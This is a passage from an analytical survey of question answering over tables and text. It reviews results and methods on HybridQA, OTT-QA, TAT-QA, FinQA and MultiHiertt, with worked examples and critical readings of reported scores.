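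A better prompt could match HProPro's 48.0 EM without a program. Agarwal and colleagues prompted the same version of GPT-4 to reason step by step on the same 200 questions, and it scored 48.5 EM and 63.0 F1. Their own system, ODYSSEY, scored 51.5 EM and 66.0 F1. They describe its EM as 7.3% better than HProPro's, a relative improvement that amounts to 3.5 points, or seven questions.

### SQL for the table, search for the text

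HybridQA tables are small enough to give to a language model whole. Larger documents usually go through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system cuts the text into chunks, retrieves the chunks that best match the question and gives them to the model. The system first has to turn any table into lines of text. *TableRAG* (Yu, Jian and Chen, 2025) points out two problems with this approach. Cutting up a table can separate values from the rows and columns that give them meaning, and, as with counting over passages, a few retrieved chunks are not enough to find a total or a maximum.

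A result from Agarwal and colleagues supports the same conclusion. GPT-4 scored 45.3 with the original table and summarised passages, but only 31.9 when the table was also summarised in prose.

TableRAG stores each table both as text chunks, alongside the passages, and in a MySQL database. To answer a question, a language model picks out one part of it, and a search returns the three best-matching chunks. If any of them comes from a table, the model also gets that table's column names with example values and writes an SQL query, which runs on the full table. The model compares the query result with the retrieved text, answers that part, and moves to the next, for at most five rounds.

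One question is who wrote and starred in the 2012 Australian comedy film with the largest cast among those released from July to December. The SQL query selects the comedies from those months, counts the commas in each film's cast cell, adds one, and takes the maximum, which gives *Kath & Kimderella*. Answering the rest of the question requires text about the film, and the reference answer is Riley, Turner and Magda Szubanski. A search that returned three chunks of a long film list could easily miss the right row.

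The question comes from HeteQA, a test of 304 questions that Yu and colleagues built. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote questions about Wikipedia tables with at least 20 rows and 7 columns, along with code to compute the answers, and two software engineers checked them. The engineers then reworded some questions to also require a Wikipedia article, for example by asking for a driver's nationality instead of the driver's name. Only 18% of the questions need both sources, so HeteQA mostly tests table operations.

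Yu and colleagues compared TableRAG with ordinary retrieval and with ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching. They used the language model Qwen-2.5-72B to judge whether each answer matched the reference in meaning. These are the percentages of answers judged correct on HeteQA.

| Model | Sources needed | Ordinary retrieval | ReAct | TableRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One | 33.2 | 26.4 | 44.9 |
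| | Both | 40.4 | 44.4 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | One | 33.6 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| | Both | 45.6 | 47.4 | 51.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | One | 23.1 | 16.9 | 37.7 |
| | Both | 36.8 | 35.7 | 44.0 |

TableRAG clearly leads on questions that need only one source. On questions that need both tables and text, it leads with two of the models but trails ReAct with Claude. These differences are small, and with only about 55 such questions, each one is worth nearly two points. On HybridQA questions whose tables have more than 100 cells, TableRAG scored about 48% with each model, compared with 37% to 43% for ReAct and 20% to 27% for ordinary retrieval. These figures are not comparable with the EM scores above, because the marking was more lenient and the selected tables were larger than average.

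The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls combining SQL with text retrieval a "critical design pattern" and uses TableRAG as a main example. This is probably right for long tables, but there is much less evidence that the pattern helps with questions that need both tables and text.

### Taking one source away

None of the four systems was tested in the controlled experiment that the 2020 comparison also lacked, in which the same model answers questions given only the passages, only the table, and both.

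Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-4 with both sources and with neither. Lei and colleagues removed stages of their system, and Shi and colleagues removed functions, but their models always had access to both table and text. Yu and colleagues came closest to testing one source alone. They ran TableRAG with DeepSeek-V3 using only SQL queries, without any Wikipedia text, and accuracy fell on both HybridQA and HeteQA. Removing the text hurt accuracy particularly on HybridQA. On HeteQA, replacing SQL with a table written out as text lowered accuracy more than removing the Wikipedia text did, as expected for a test made mostly of table operations.

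That second change kept the table's contents available to the model, so it tested the effect of the table's form, not of removing the table. The experiments therefore lack a text-only condition. This matters mainly because a better passage-only reader might have closed the 2020 gap on answers found in passages.

### Scores since 2020

The highest scores on HybridQA still come from models trained on it. The table lists the main results in order. It includes *TTQA-RS* (2024), which breaks each question into sub-questions for Meta's open model Llama-3-70B. It also includes the results Park, Kim and Han (2026) report in *SPARTA*, where they ran ODYSSEY and HProPro with GPT-5.

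| Year | System | Trained on HybridQA | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | HYBRIDER | Yes | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| 2021 | Eisenschlos and colleagues | Yes | 62.8 | 70.2 |
| 2021 | Kumar and colleagues | Yes | 64.3 | 71.9 |
| 2023 | S3HQA | Yes | 67.9 | 75.5 |
| 2024 | HProPro with GPT-4 | No | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| 2024 | TTQA-RS with Llama-3-70B | No | 64.0 | 74.2 |
| 2025 | ODYSSEY with GPT-4 | No | 58.4 | 71.8 |
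| 2026 | ODYSSEY with GPT-5 | No | 55.3 | 69.5 |
| 2026 | HProPro with GPT-5 | No | 59.7 | 70.5 |
| 2020 | People | | 88.2 | 93.5 |

Systems trained on HybridQA gained 24 points of EM in three years, closing a little over half the gap between HYBRIDER's score and the human score. Later systems, which use general models without training on HybridQA, still score lower than the trained ones.

Small differences between scores from different papers mean little on HybridQA. Agarwal and colleagues reported 44.2 EM for ODYSSEY with GPT-3.5, but Park and colleagues got 32.7 with a GPT-3.5 model. That 11.5-point gap is larger than most of the gaps between systems in the table. Given this variation, ODYSSEY's apparent drop from 58.4 with GPT-4 to 55.3 with GPT-5 is no evidence that GPT-5 is worse.

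Comparisons within Park and colleagues' own results are safer. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 raised ODYSSEY's score by 23 points and HProPro's by 38, from 21.4 to 59.7. The strength of the model seems to matter more for writing a correct program for an unfamiliar table than for reading a few selected rows. Both systems score about 30 F1 points lower on the harder questions in Park and colleagues' own test.

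Researchers still use HybridQA. For example, *Executable Schema Contracts* (2026) includes it among four tests of whole question-answering systems. GPT-5 was released in 2025 and is no longer among the strongest models, so its score of 59.7 does not show the limit of what current models can do.

### Why trained models do well on exact match

A 2023 system built on small models beats one that uses GPT-5, partly because EM favors a particular style of answer. A model trained on tens of thousands of HybridQA's short reference answers learns to write just "Southeastern Conference". A general model may add "(SEC)", which fails EM even though many readers would find the longer answer more helpful.

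Lei and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the evidence that S3HQA had selected and asked for the answer. It scored 33.1 exact match (EM). Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the score to 57.1. Two examples can't teach a model much about reasoning over tables, so most of the gain probably came from showing it what an answer should look like. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples raised the score to 52.9, so the style of the answer was not the only problem. With both, GPT-3.5 reached 60.3 EM on the development set, where the trained S3HQA system got 68.4.

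The gap between EM and F1 also suggests that general models lose marks for wording. The gap is 7.6 points for S3HQA, but 10.8 for HProPro and 14.2 for ODYSSEY when both use GPT-5. Agarwal and colleagues examined ODYSSEY's 41 errors in a sample of 100 questions and found that 17 were correct answers in different words, such as "hosted by Regis Philbin" where the reference had only the name. Only 3 were wrong answers that GPT-4 gave despite having the evidence it needed. Shi and colleagues attributed 25% of HProPro's errors to wording.

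Counting those answers as correct would raise ODYSSEY from 59 to 76 on that sample and HProPro from 48 to about 61 on its 200 questions. But trained systems would gain too. Ignoring the wording errors that Eisenschlos and colleagues counted would raise their trained system's development score from 63.4 to about 83. The comparison is rough because the three groups may not have been equally lenient, but answer format can't be the whole reason for the trained systems' lead. Training also teaches a model how HybridQA's questions tend to refer to rows and passages, and S3HQA's retriever shows how much that helps.

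General models score much higher when a marker judges answers by meaning rather than by exact match (EM). *Exploring Performance Contrasts in TableQA* (2024) used GPT-4 as the marker and reported scores between 74.5% and 82.3% for Llama-3-70B on HybridQA, depending on the prompt. The same model got 64.0 EM in *TTQA-RS*, though with a different method. GPT-4's marks agreed with human marks on 93.6% of a sample of 800 answers from three tests. The 82.3% is not directly comparable with the human score of 88.2, which is an EM score and would also be higher if the answers were judged by meaning.

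## OTT-QA: when the table and the text must first be found

HybridQA gives a system the right table and its linked passages along with every question, but most people with a question have neither. In *Open Question Answering over Tables and Text*, Wenhu Chen, who led the work on HybridQA, and four colleagues therefore turned it into a harder test, OTT-QA (Open Table-and-Text Question Answering). In OTT-QA, the system gets only the question and must search for the evidence.

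### Questions that make sense alone

HybridQA's workers wrote each question with a table in front of them, so many of the questions are unclear without it. One mentions "the players", which is clear beside a table of Netherlands players but could mean any players in a search of all Wikipedia. Without its table, a question about "the tallest lighthouse" would likewise have to name the list it refers to.

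Crowd workers rewrote the questions in two rounds. In the first round, they could add only the words needed to give each question a single answer, using the page title, the section title and the text around the table. This made some questions clumsy, so Chen's team sent the worst 25% back for shortening.

All of HybridQA's questions are about the same 13,000 tables, so a system could gain an unfair advantage by learning to favour those tables. OTT-QA therefore adds 2,200 new questions about 1,100 other tables, mainly for development and testing. It has 41,469 training questions, 2,214 development questions and 2,158 test questions. The test answers are secret, so anyone who wants a test score has to submit predictions.

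### Ten million places to look

The search covers more than 400,000 Wikipedia tables, which average 320 words. Most language models of the time could read only 512 tokens, so the team cut the tables into single rows. Each row keeps its column headings and the titles of its page and section, plus a mark on any value that is the highest or lowest in its column. The mark makes it clear from the Fenn Rock row alone that 42 metres is the greatest height. Cutting up the tables produces about 5 million segments, which a system must search together with 5 million passages from the openings of Wikipedia articles.

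The tables in the development and test sets have no hyperlinks, because tables outside Wikipedia rarely have them, so a system has to work out which passage goes with which cell.

The missing links matter about as much as the missing table. The UCSB NLP group's code page, *Open Table-and-Text Question Answering (OTT-QA)*, reports that a simple search on titles and column headings ranked the right table first for 41.0% of development questions. HYBRIDER scored 44.1 EM on the development questions when it had the true table and links. If finding the table were the only new difficulty, it should have scored about 18 (0.41 × 44.1) with the top search result. It scored 8.7, so rebuilding the links by word matching probably about halved the remaining score.

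The larger pool also makes it possible to answer some questions without the table, because the text now consists of the opening of every Wikipedia article, and some of these openings repeat facts from the tables. Chen's team read 100 questions and judged that 9% could be answered from one passage, 18% from two passages and 4% from two tables. By the strict definition, those questions are no longer cross-source.

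### Searching in steps

Chen's team built two baselines that search again after each hop. The simpler one, which matches words, first finds ten table rows and ten passages, then uses each row to look for five more passages and each passage title to look for five more rows. In the tallest-lighthouse example, the first search would have to find the Fenn Rock row, and the second could then look for Tomas Hale.

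The other baseline turns the question and every row or passage into vectors and looks for the closest matches. It searches in three rounds, keeping eight results in the first, up to four for each of those in the second, and up to two for each of those in the third, for a maximum of 104 in all.

Like HYBRIDER, both suffer from *error propagation* because they cannot undo an early mistake. The risk is greater here because the first step has to pick from millions of rows instead of the rows of a single table.

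Training is also a problem because OTT-QA, like HybridQA, records only the final answers. The team guessed the reasoning steps by matching words, which gave the vector-based system poor training data. Within a limit of 4,096 tokens, the text this system retrieved included the block with the answer for only 27.2% of development questions, compared with 35.8% for retrieval by word matching.

### Linking before the search

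The team's alternative, *early fusion*, connects each table row to its passages before anyone asks a question. Finding the right passages is difficult because table cells are often abbreviated. A table about the NCAA Division I Men's Football Tournament, for example, has a cell that reads "Penn State". A search for those words finds the article on Penn State University, but the cell's original link led to "Penn State Nittany Lions football".

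The team trained GPT-2, an early language model, on rows whose true links were known. For each link in a row, GPT-2 writes a fuller search phrase that is closer to the right article's title. A word-matching search then uses this phrase to find the passage. The row and its passages form a *fused block*.

A BERT model turns each block into a vector, and one search finds the blocks closest to the question. In the lighthouse example, the fused block would contain the height of Fenn Rock, the mark for the tallest, the name Tomas Hale and the words "ship's carpenter". The question overlaps with several of these. The bridge is already inside the block, so the system doesn't have to find it.

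To get more training data, the team also made artificial questions. They made each one by deleting a random half of the words in a row and adding a sentence from one of the row's passages, then trained the retriever to find the original block.

Fusion raised the share of questions whose answer block was in the retrieved text from 35.8% to 48.1% with word matching and from 27.2% to 52.4% with vector search. It did so even though linking was poor, with an F1 of about 50. Without GPT-2's search phrases, the full system's EM on the development set fell from 28.1 to 22.1.

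### Reading fifteen blocks together

A retriever that searches ten million items will often rank the right block below first, so the reader needs to process several. The standard reader of the time processed them one at a time. It chose an answer from each block, multiplied its confidence in that answer by the retriever's score for the block, and returned the answer with the highest product. This fails when the evidence is split between blocks. One question asks how many points per game LeBron James scored in the NBA season suspended by COVID. If one block gives his scoring averages and another says which season was suspended, a reader that processes them separately can't tell which average is correct.

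The *cross-block reader* uses ETC, a model built for long inputs, to read 4,096 tokens at once, or roughly 15 fused blocks. An ordinary model compares every token with every other, which takes about 16.8 million comparisons for 4,096 tokens. ETC compares each token only with those within 84 tokens of it in the same block, which takes very roughly a fiftieth as many comparisons. Each block also has a summary vector, and information passes between blocks through these vectors, so a block about the suspended season can affect how the model reads the one with the averages.

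The team tested both ideas separately and together. These are EM scores on the test set.

| | One block at a time | Cross-block reader |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step search | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| Fused blocks | 13.4 | 27.2 |

Fusion alone added 3.8 points and the new reader alone added 7.3, while the two together added 17.6. The team sees this as a sign that the two parts help each other. Some of the extra gain is expected because finding and reading are successive steps, so their success rates multiply. Fusion improved the score by a factor of 1.40 and the reader by 1.76, which together predict a score of 23.6. The actual score was 3.6 points higher, which may be because fused blocks are easier to combine, since each one already holds connected evidence.

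Retrieval caused more of the best system's errors than reading did. In the team's error analysis, the retriever missed the right block for 49% of questions, and the reader then chose the wrong answer for another 23%. Some failures came from abbreviations, such as "NYU" for New York University. Others came from near-duplicate tables. For example, the Wikipedia page listing people from RMIT University has more than ten similar tables.

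### The same reader with one source

In 2020, HybridQA compared a combined model with single-source models of quite different design. OTT-QA makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the cross-block reader and restricting what the retriever may search. The exception is the last row of the table, which uses HYBRIDER as the reader and involves no search.

| Evidence | Reader | Test EM |
|---|---|---|
| Tables only | Cross-block | 4.4 |
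| Text only | Cross-block | 8.8 |
| Fused blocks | Cross-block | 27.2 |
| Fused blocks with the true links | Cross-block | 35.0 |
| The true table and links, no search | HYBRIDER | 43.0 |

The two single-source systems together answered at most 13.2% of the test questions, even if they never succeeded on the same one. The fused system therefore answered about 300 questions (at least 14.0% of the test) that neither of them did. This is better evidence for the value of using both sources than HybridQA provided, because a weak reader model can't explain the gap.

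This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of having both sources, because fusion also improves the search, and a system with only one source has nothing to fuse. The step-by-step search also had access to both sources, and it scored 16.9 with the same reader. Judging by that score, access to both sources added about 8 points over text alone, and linking them in advance added another 10.

The team read 100 questions by hand, and the results help to explain why the text-only system scored just 8.8. Passages alone were enough to answer about 27% of the questions, 9% with one passage and 18% with two. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 36%, but even the low end is twice the system's score. Missing facts explain why the system failed on most of the other 73%, but not why it also missed roughly two-thirds of the questions that its passages could answer.

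The combined system did no better by this measure. It had every fact it needed but answered 27.2% of the questions, while the text-only system answered about a third of those within its reach. The comparison is rough, and lucky guesses may have helped the text-only system. But it suggests that losing the tables hurt that system mainly by making some questions unanswerable, and that its other errors came from the difficulty of finding and reading the right passages, which the combined system shared.

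Using the true links raised the fused system's score by nearly 8 points, so mistakes like the one with Penn State lower the score by roughly that much. The 43.0 in the last row is harder to interpret because both the evidence and the reader changed. Chen's team offered it as a rough upper limit for the task.

### CORE and COS

That limit lasted about two years. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Open-domain Question Answering via Chain of Reasoning over Heterogeneous Knowledge*, presented CORE, which scored 47.3 on the test set without being given the true table or links. They give two likely reasons. CORE's reader could take in about 25,000 tokens, far more than earlier readers. Many questions could also be answered in more than one way, so tables other than the official one could help, whereas HYBRIDER had been given only that one.

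CORE searches for table rows first and then joins passages to them. It retrieves 100 pieces of tables, and a *linker* finds the names in them and matches each to a passage. As before, a name can be ambiguous: in a volleyball table, "VCU" means the VCU Rams, not Virginia Commonwealth University. The linker therefore compares vectors computed from the whole table, not just the letters in the cell.

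This produces far too many pairs of rows and passages, so a *chainer* picks the best 50. It uses T0, a general language model, without any further training, and asks how likely T0 would be to write the question after reading each piece of evidence. For a table piece t, a passage p and a question q, the score is

S(t, q) + α × T0(q | t) + β × T0(q | p),

where S is the retriever's score for the table, T0(q | t) and T0(q | p) are the average log-probabilities of the question's words given the table and the passage, and α and β are weights.

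On the development set, Ma and colleagues found that the first search returned a relevant piece of table among its top 20 results for 83.8% of questions, but returned the answer itself for only 31.8%. Adding the linker and chainer raised the second figure to 74.5%. This suggests that the table in OTT-QA often leads to the answer without containing it.

The CORE experiments also show how much chaining helps. Without question-based ranking, CORE scored 38.7 EM. Still without this ranking, the score fell to 29.1 when the reader received the same kind of evidence as separate pieces, with no row joined to its passage. The reader could in principle have combined the pieces itself, but it evidently did this badly.

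The following year the same group replaced CORE's separate parts with a single retriever, COS, described in *Chain-of-Skills* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). It has five "skills", including finding names, linking them to articles, and searching again with the question and an earlier result combined. The skills share most of one network but have their own attention layers, because training them all on the same layers made them interfere with each other.

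COS scored 54.9 on the test set and 56.9 on the development set, where CORE scored 49.0. With the newer reader that COS used, CORE scored 51.4 on the development set, so about 2.4 points of the 7.9-point improvement came from the reader and 5.5 from better retrieval.

### HELIOS

Early fusion fixes the links before the question is known, so it can miss links that some questions need. *HELIOS* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football draft table that links a player to the article on the University of Notre Dame. A question about the school's colours instead needs the article on its sports teams, the Notre Dame Fighting Irish. Fused blocks also contain a lot of irrelevant text. For example, a row in a table of Grammy winners may come with four passages when the question concerns only one. *Late fusion*, the paper's term for the approach of CORE and COS, avoids some of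 this by making connections after the question arrives, but it first searches for rows or passages alone and can easily pick the wrong table.

HELIOS, first published in July 2025, combines the two approaches in three stages:

1. It links rows to passages in advance but stores each row-and-passage pair separately instead of as one large block. For each word in the question, the search takes the best-matching word in the pair, and it adds up these matches to score the pair.
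2. It picks the ten most promising rows and passages from the results and searches again from each of them, using the question plus that row or passage. This can add links that the first stage didn't have, such as the one to the Fighting Irish.
3. A language model looks at what is left. If the question needs a comparison down a column, such as finding the most recent winner of an award, the model gets the whole table and picks the row. It then discards passages that seem irrelevant.

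HELIOS scored 57.0 on the test set, against 54.9 for COS, a lead of about 45 questions. Retrieval improved much more, with the answer appearing in the top two results for 63.3% of development questions, up from 44.4% for COS. But the reader model receives the top 50 results, and at that depth the figures are much closer, at 94.2% and 87.8%.

The third stage, the language model's reasoning, contributed little to the final answers. Without it, HELIOS scored 59.0 EM on the development set instead of 59.3, a difference of about seven questions, and took 2.2 seconds per question instead of 5.1. The language model mostly helped to put the right evidence at the top, which matters little to a reader that receives 50 results. In 12 cases it also failed to select the correct passage. Without the second stage, the extra search, the score fell to 56.9, the same as COS, so that stage seems to account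 for HELIOS's whole lead over COS.

The HELIOS figures also show that OTT-QA's difficulty now lies more in reading than in retrieval. In 2020, the first 4,096 tokens of retrieved text included the answer block for 52.4% of development questions, and the system answered 28.1% of all questions correctly, equal to a little over half of those 52.4%. For HELIOS, the first 4,096 tokens contain the answer for 91.8% of questions, and 59.3% of its answers are correct, equal to about 65% of those 91.8%. Retrieval has improved by roughly three-quarters and reading by about a fifth. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement in retrieval, because the HELIOS figure counts any appearance of the answer text, even in an irrelevant passage. Some of the remaining reading errors are probably differences in wording, as on HybridQA.

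### N2N-GQA and the question of the graph

All these systems were trained on OTT-QA's questions. *N2N-GQA* (Sharafath, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) uses general language models without that training. A language model first breaks the question into steps. For each step, the system retrieves 20 items and links those that share distinctive words in a graph. It keeps the best five to ten, and a language model extracts the bridge from them to use in the next search. Finally, the system pools the evidence from all the steps, prunes it to between 12 and 25 items and asks a language model for the answer.

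With GPT-4.1, N2N-GQA scored 48.8 EM on 500 development questions, which Sharafath and colleagues compare with CORE's 49.0 on the full set. The margin of error with 500 questions is more than four points either way, so the scores are close but don't show that the two systems perform equally well. The result is still striking because CORE needed tens of thousands of training questions.

The results for simpler versions of the system show what each part added.

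| Version (EM on 500 questions) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, no steps | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Question broken into steps | 28.6 | 31.4 | 37.6 |
| Graph, ranked by relevance only | 48.5 | 47.4 | 39.8 |
| Graph, ranked by relevance and connections | 48.8 | 47.6 | 40.8 |

Sharafath and colleagues attribute the improvement to organising the evidence as a graph, citing the 19.9-point jump for GPT-4.1. The table doesn't quite support this. The graph's connections affect the ranking through a measure of how well connected each item is, which the third version switches off. That version orders and prunes items by relevance alone, so its gain probably comes from other changes, such as passing on a short selection that always includes at least two passages and two tables. Switching the connections on added only 0.3 points for GPT-4.1, or one or two questions.

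The jump also depends heavily on the model. For Llama-3-70B it was only 2.2 points, and F1 fell slightly. Llama also beat GPT-4.1 by nine points when both had the steps but no graph, although it is the weaker model. The final prompt tells the model to reply "Not enough Context" when the evidence is insufficient, and GPT-4.1 may follow this instruction more closely, losing marks on questions that Llama guesses correctly. If so, part of GPT-4.1's gain came from evidence clean enough for it to answer.

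### Comparing scores, and people

The main scores on the full search task are below. The N2N-GQA score is for its sample of 500 questions.

| Year | System | Trained on OTT-QA | Development EM | Test EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | HYBRIDER with a search added | Yes | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| 2020 | Fused blocks and cross-block reader | Yes | 28.1 | 27.2 |
| 2022 | CORE | Yes | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| 2023 | COS | Yes | 56.9 | 54.9 |
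| 2025 | HELIOS | Yes | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| 2026 | N2N-GQA with GPT-4.1 | No | 48.8 | |

Some recent OTT-QA results don't belong in this table because the researchers made the search easier. *CRAFT* (2025) reports answer scores for a system that finds the tables itself but is given the correct passages. In *SAGE*, Titiya, Khoja and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of 22,886 items built from the development set, several hundred times smaller than the full pool. Following connections between items let their system raise the share of relevant evidence in the top 20 results by 5.7 points. The gain may hold at full scale, but we can't tell from this experiment.

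There seems to be no human score for OTT-QA. Chen's team didn't measure one, the project's results page lists only systems, and later papers compare their systems only with each other. HybridQA's human score of 88.2 doesn't apply to OTT-QA, because those workers were given the right table. Someone searching Wikipedia from the question alone might choose another table with a slightly different answer, or find that a rewritten question still has two reasonable readings. Without a human score, nobody can say how far above HELIOS's 57.0 a better system could score.

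## Financial reports: arithmetic across tables and notes

Most questions in HybridQA and OTT-QA have answers that a system can copy from a page, such as a name, a date or a phrase. The answer to a question about a company report is often a number that is not on the page and must be calculated. TAT-QA and FinQA, both from 2021, and MultiHiertt, from 2022, focus on such questions. Each supplies the relevant table and text with the question, so a system has at most a few pages to search.

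### A share of Microsoft's revenue

*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) uses 2,757 tables from 182 financial reports. Each table comes with at least two paragraphs that describe or add to it. About 30 students of finance and similar subjects wrote 16,552 questions about the tables and paragraphs. One question, on a Microsoft report, is what share of total revenue came from the commercial cloud business in 2019.

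The table gives total revenue as 125,843, under the heading "in millions". It has no row for commercial cloud revenue, but the paragraph below gives the figure as $38.1 billion, or 38,100 million. Commercial cloud's share of total revenue is therefore 38,100 / 125,843, or 30.28%.

A system that ignores the units divides 38.1 by 125,843 and wrongly gets 0.03%. A system that ignores the paragraph may use the table's row for "Server products and cloud services" and get 25.9%, which looks reasonable but is wrong because, according to the paragraph, commercial cloud revenue is spread over several rows.

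The question is parallel, so unlike most HybridQA questions it has no bridge.

### Garmin's vested shares

For *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven finance professionals to write 8,281 questions about pages from the reports of large American companies. The professionals also wrote a program of up to five steps to calculate each answer.

One question is about shares in the electronics company Garmin that vested, meaning that employees gained full rights to them. It asks how the number changed from 2005 to 2006, "considering the weighted average fair value of options". The table gives that average as $20.01 for 2006 and $9.48 for 2005. The text gives the total fair value of the shares that vested as $9,413 and $8,249. The program has three steps:

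1. divide(9413, 20.01) = 470.4
2. divide(8249, 9.48) = 870.1
3. subtract(#0, #1) = −399.7

Here #0 and #1 stand for the results of steps 1 and 2. The program returns a fall of about 400, with no unit. The text doesn't say whether $9,413 is in dollars or thousands of dollars, but its next sentence values Garmin's outstanding options at $204.1 million, so the smaller amounts are almost certainly in thousands, and the fall was about 400,000 shares. A system can score full marks without working this out.

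The formula is also imprecise. It uses $20.01, the average value of the options that Garmin granted in 2006, but Garmin probably granted most of the options that vested that year before 2006, at other values. An accountant might object to this method, but it follows from the question's wording.

### Tagging numbers and choosing an operator

Zhu and colleagues tested HYBRIDER on TAT-QA, where its exact-match (EM) score was only 6.3. HYBRIDER can't calculate, and TAT-QA's table cells have no links for it to follow.

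TagOp, the system introduced with the TAT-QA dataset, reads the question, table and paragraphs together and tags each cell and word as relevant or not. It then picks one of ten operators. Three copy out tagged text, and the others calculate, for example by adding, counting, dividing or finding a percentage change. For subtraction, division and percentage change, TagOp uses the two numbers it scored as most likely to be relevant, and a separate classifier decides which comes first. It also predicts the scale of the answer (thousand, million, billion, percent or none).

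Another question on the Microsoft table is how much of the 2018 revenue did not come from devices. TagOp should tag 110,360 and 5,134, choose subtraction, put the larger number first and predict "million", which gives 105,226 million.

TagOp is poorly suited to the cloud question because it predicts a scale only for the answer. Zhu and colleagues describe no step that converts one input to the units of the other, so TagOp would apparently divide 38.1 by 125,843. It also applies only one of its ten operators per question, and 6.6% of the test questions need a calculation that none of them can do.

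TagOp scored 50.1 EM on the test set. Zhu and colleagues examined 100 of its errors and found that it had tagged the wrong evidence in 55 and missed some of the evidence in 29. Only 9 came from calculating wrongly with the right numbers, 4 from calculations TagOp didn't support and 3 from getting the scale wrong.

### Writing a program and running it

FinQANet, Chen and colleagues' system for FinQA, can chain several operations. It first turns each table row into a sentence, such as "the risk-free interest rate of 2006 is 5%", and uses BERT to score every sentence on the page against the question. The three highest-scoring sentences go to a generator, which writes a program one piece at a time. Each piece is a number or row name from the retrieved sentences, an operation, a constant such as 1,000, or the result of an earlier step. Grammar rules block any piece that would make the program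 invalid, and ordinary code then runs the finished program.

Chen and colleagues measure *execution accuracy*, the share of programs that produce the reference answer, and *program accuracy*, the share that are mathematically equivalent to the reference program. FinQANet got 61.2% execution accuracy and 58.9% program accuracy.

The two scores differ because a wrong program can produce the right number. One question asks for the percentage change in the total value of a company's non-vested shares. There were 762 shares worth 42 each in one year and 713 worth 42 each in the next. The reference program multiplies the number of shares by their value before comparing the years, while FinQANet's program compares only the numbers of shares. Chen and colleagues list this as an error, but both programs give −6.4% because the value per share didn't change. Similar shortcuts also affect questions about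 Wikipedia.

Running a program removes arithmetic mistakes. When Chen and colleagues had the same system write the answer directly, it scored 0.3%. But a program that runs without crashing may still use the wrong numbers. One question asked what percentage of a $1.4 billion credit facility, described in the text, was made up by a $945.5 million revolving facility. The right program converts 1.4 billion to 1,400 million and gets 67.5%, but FinQANet divided by 1,000 and got 94.6%.

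Chen and colleagues also gave the generator the correct sentences and rows, so that it no longer depended on the retriever, but accuracy rose only to 70.0%. On the other 30% of questions, the system chose the wrong calculation even though it had the numbers it needed and did the arithmetic perfectly.

Stronger models have the same trouble. *MoCA-Agent* (Abdallah, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) cites results on MultiHiertt for o1, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI. Even with the full tables, o1 scored 38% when it reasoned in words and 49% with symbolic reasoning, in which a computer does the arithmetic. The paper's own system tries to catch bad inputs before the program runs. It splits a question into small claims about facts, formulas, units and signs, and four copies of a language model with different roles "buy" or "sell" each claim. The program may not use claims that this market rejects.

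Language models that write programs also do well on FinQA with the right examples in the prompt. Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025), in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, scored 75.3% with GPT-4. Of 100 errors they reviewed, 9 came from retrieval, 7 from faulty reference answers, and the other 84 from mistakes of logic.

### Are mixed questions harder?

Only about one in seven FinQA questions needs both the table and the text. Chen and colleagues report FinQANet's execution accuracy by evidence source and by number of steps.

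| FinQA questions | Share of all questions | FinQANet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 62.4% | 67.4% |
| Text only | 23.4% | 54.9% |
| Table and text | 14.2% | 43.8% |
| One step | 59.1% | 67.6% |
| Two steps | 32.7% | 59.1% |
| Three or more steps | 8.2% | 22.8% |

Mixed questions had the lowest accuracy of the three source types, but that may be because they take more steps. Chen and colleagues don't break down the results by source and number of steps together, which would test this. If every mixed question took at least two steps and was no harder than other questions of the same length, about 42% of them would need three or more steps to bring accuracy down to 43.8%. Those questions would make up nearly three-quarters of all FinQA programs with three or more steps, although mixed questions are only a seventh of the dataset. This is possible, since converting units often adds a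 step, but it seems unlikely. Mixing the sources probably adds some difficulty of its own.

A high FinQA score is weak evidence that a model can combine tables and text, though. Chen and colleagues found that FinQANet scored 45.8% with only facts from the table and 15.8% with only facts from the text. These add up to 61.6%, slightly more than the 61.2% it scored with both. The same comparison on HybridQA showed that HYBRIDER must have answered some questions that neither single-source model could, but the FinQA scores don't show this for FinQANet.

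The pattern is reversed on TAT-QA, where TagOp's EM was 58.3 on mixed questions, 47.8 on table questions and 43.3 on text questions. Among questions that need arithmetic, it was 46.5 on mixed questions, 41.1 on table questions and 27.3 on text questions. One explanation is that TAT-QA defines "mixed" more loosely. An annotator could label a question as mixed if the text only explained a table heading, and such a question may need no number from the text.

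*MultiHiertt* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2022) has 10,440 questions about documents that average nearly four tables each, most of them with nested headings. One question is how much total sales rose in 2018 in the segment with the most funds in 2017. A table of funding shows that this segment was Aerospace Systems, with $9,560 million. A separate table shows that its product sales rose from $10,064 million to $11,087 million, while its service sales fell from $2,067 million to $2,009 million. Total sales therefore rose by 1,023 − 58 = $965 million.

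"Aerospace Systems" is a bridge between two tables, so the question isn't cross-source. The nested headings can also mislead a system, because each segment in the sales table has its own "Product" row. A system that looks only for "Product" and "2018" will find 2,894, which belongs to Innovation Systems.

Zhao and colleagues built a system called MT2Net, which writes out every cell as a sentence with all its headings and then generates a program much as FinQANet does. It scored 36.2 EM, compared with 31.7 for FinQANet and 17.8 for TagOp. These are its EM scores by the evidence a question needs:

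| | All such questions | Those needing two or more tables |
|---|---|---|
| Tables only | 36.8 | 24.3 |
| Tables and text | 33.0 | 21.0 |

Scores were three or four points lower on questions that also needed the text, and about twelve points lower on questions that needed a second table. MT2Net's score also fell from 43.6 on one-step questions to 15.1 on those with more than three steps. Across the three tests, the length of the calculation and the number of tables affected accuracy more consistently than whether the question required both tables and text.

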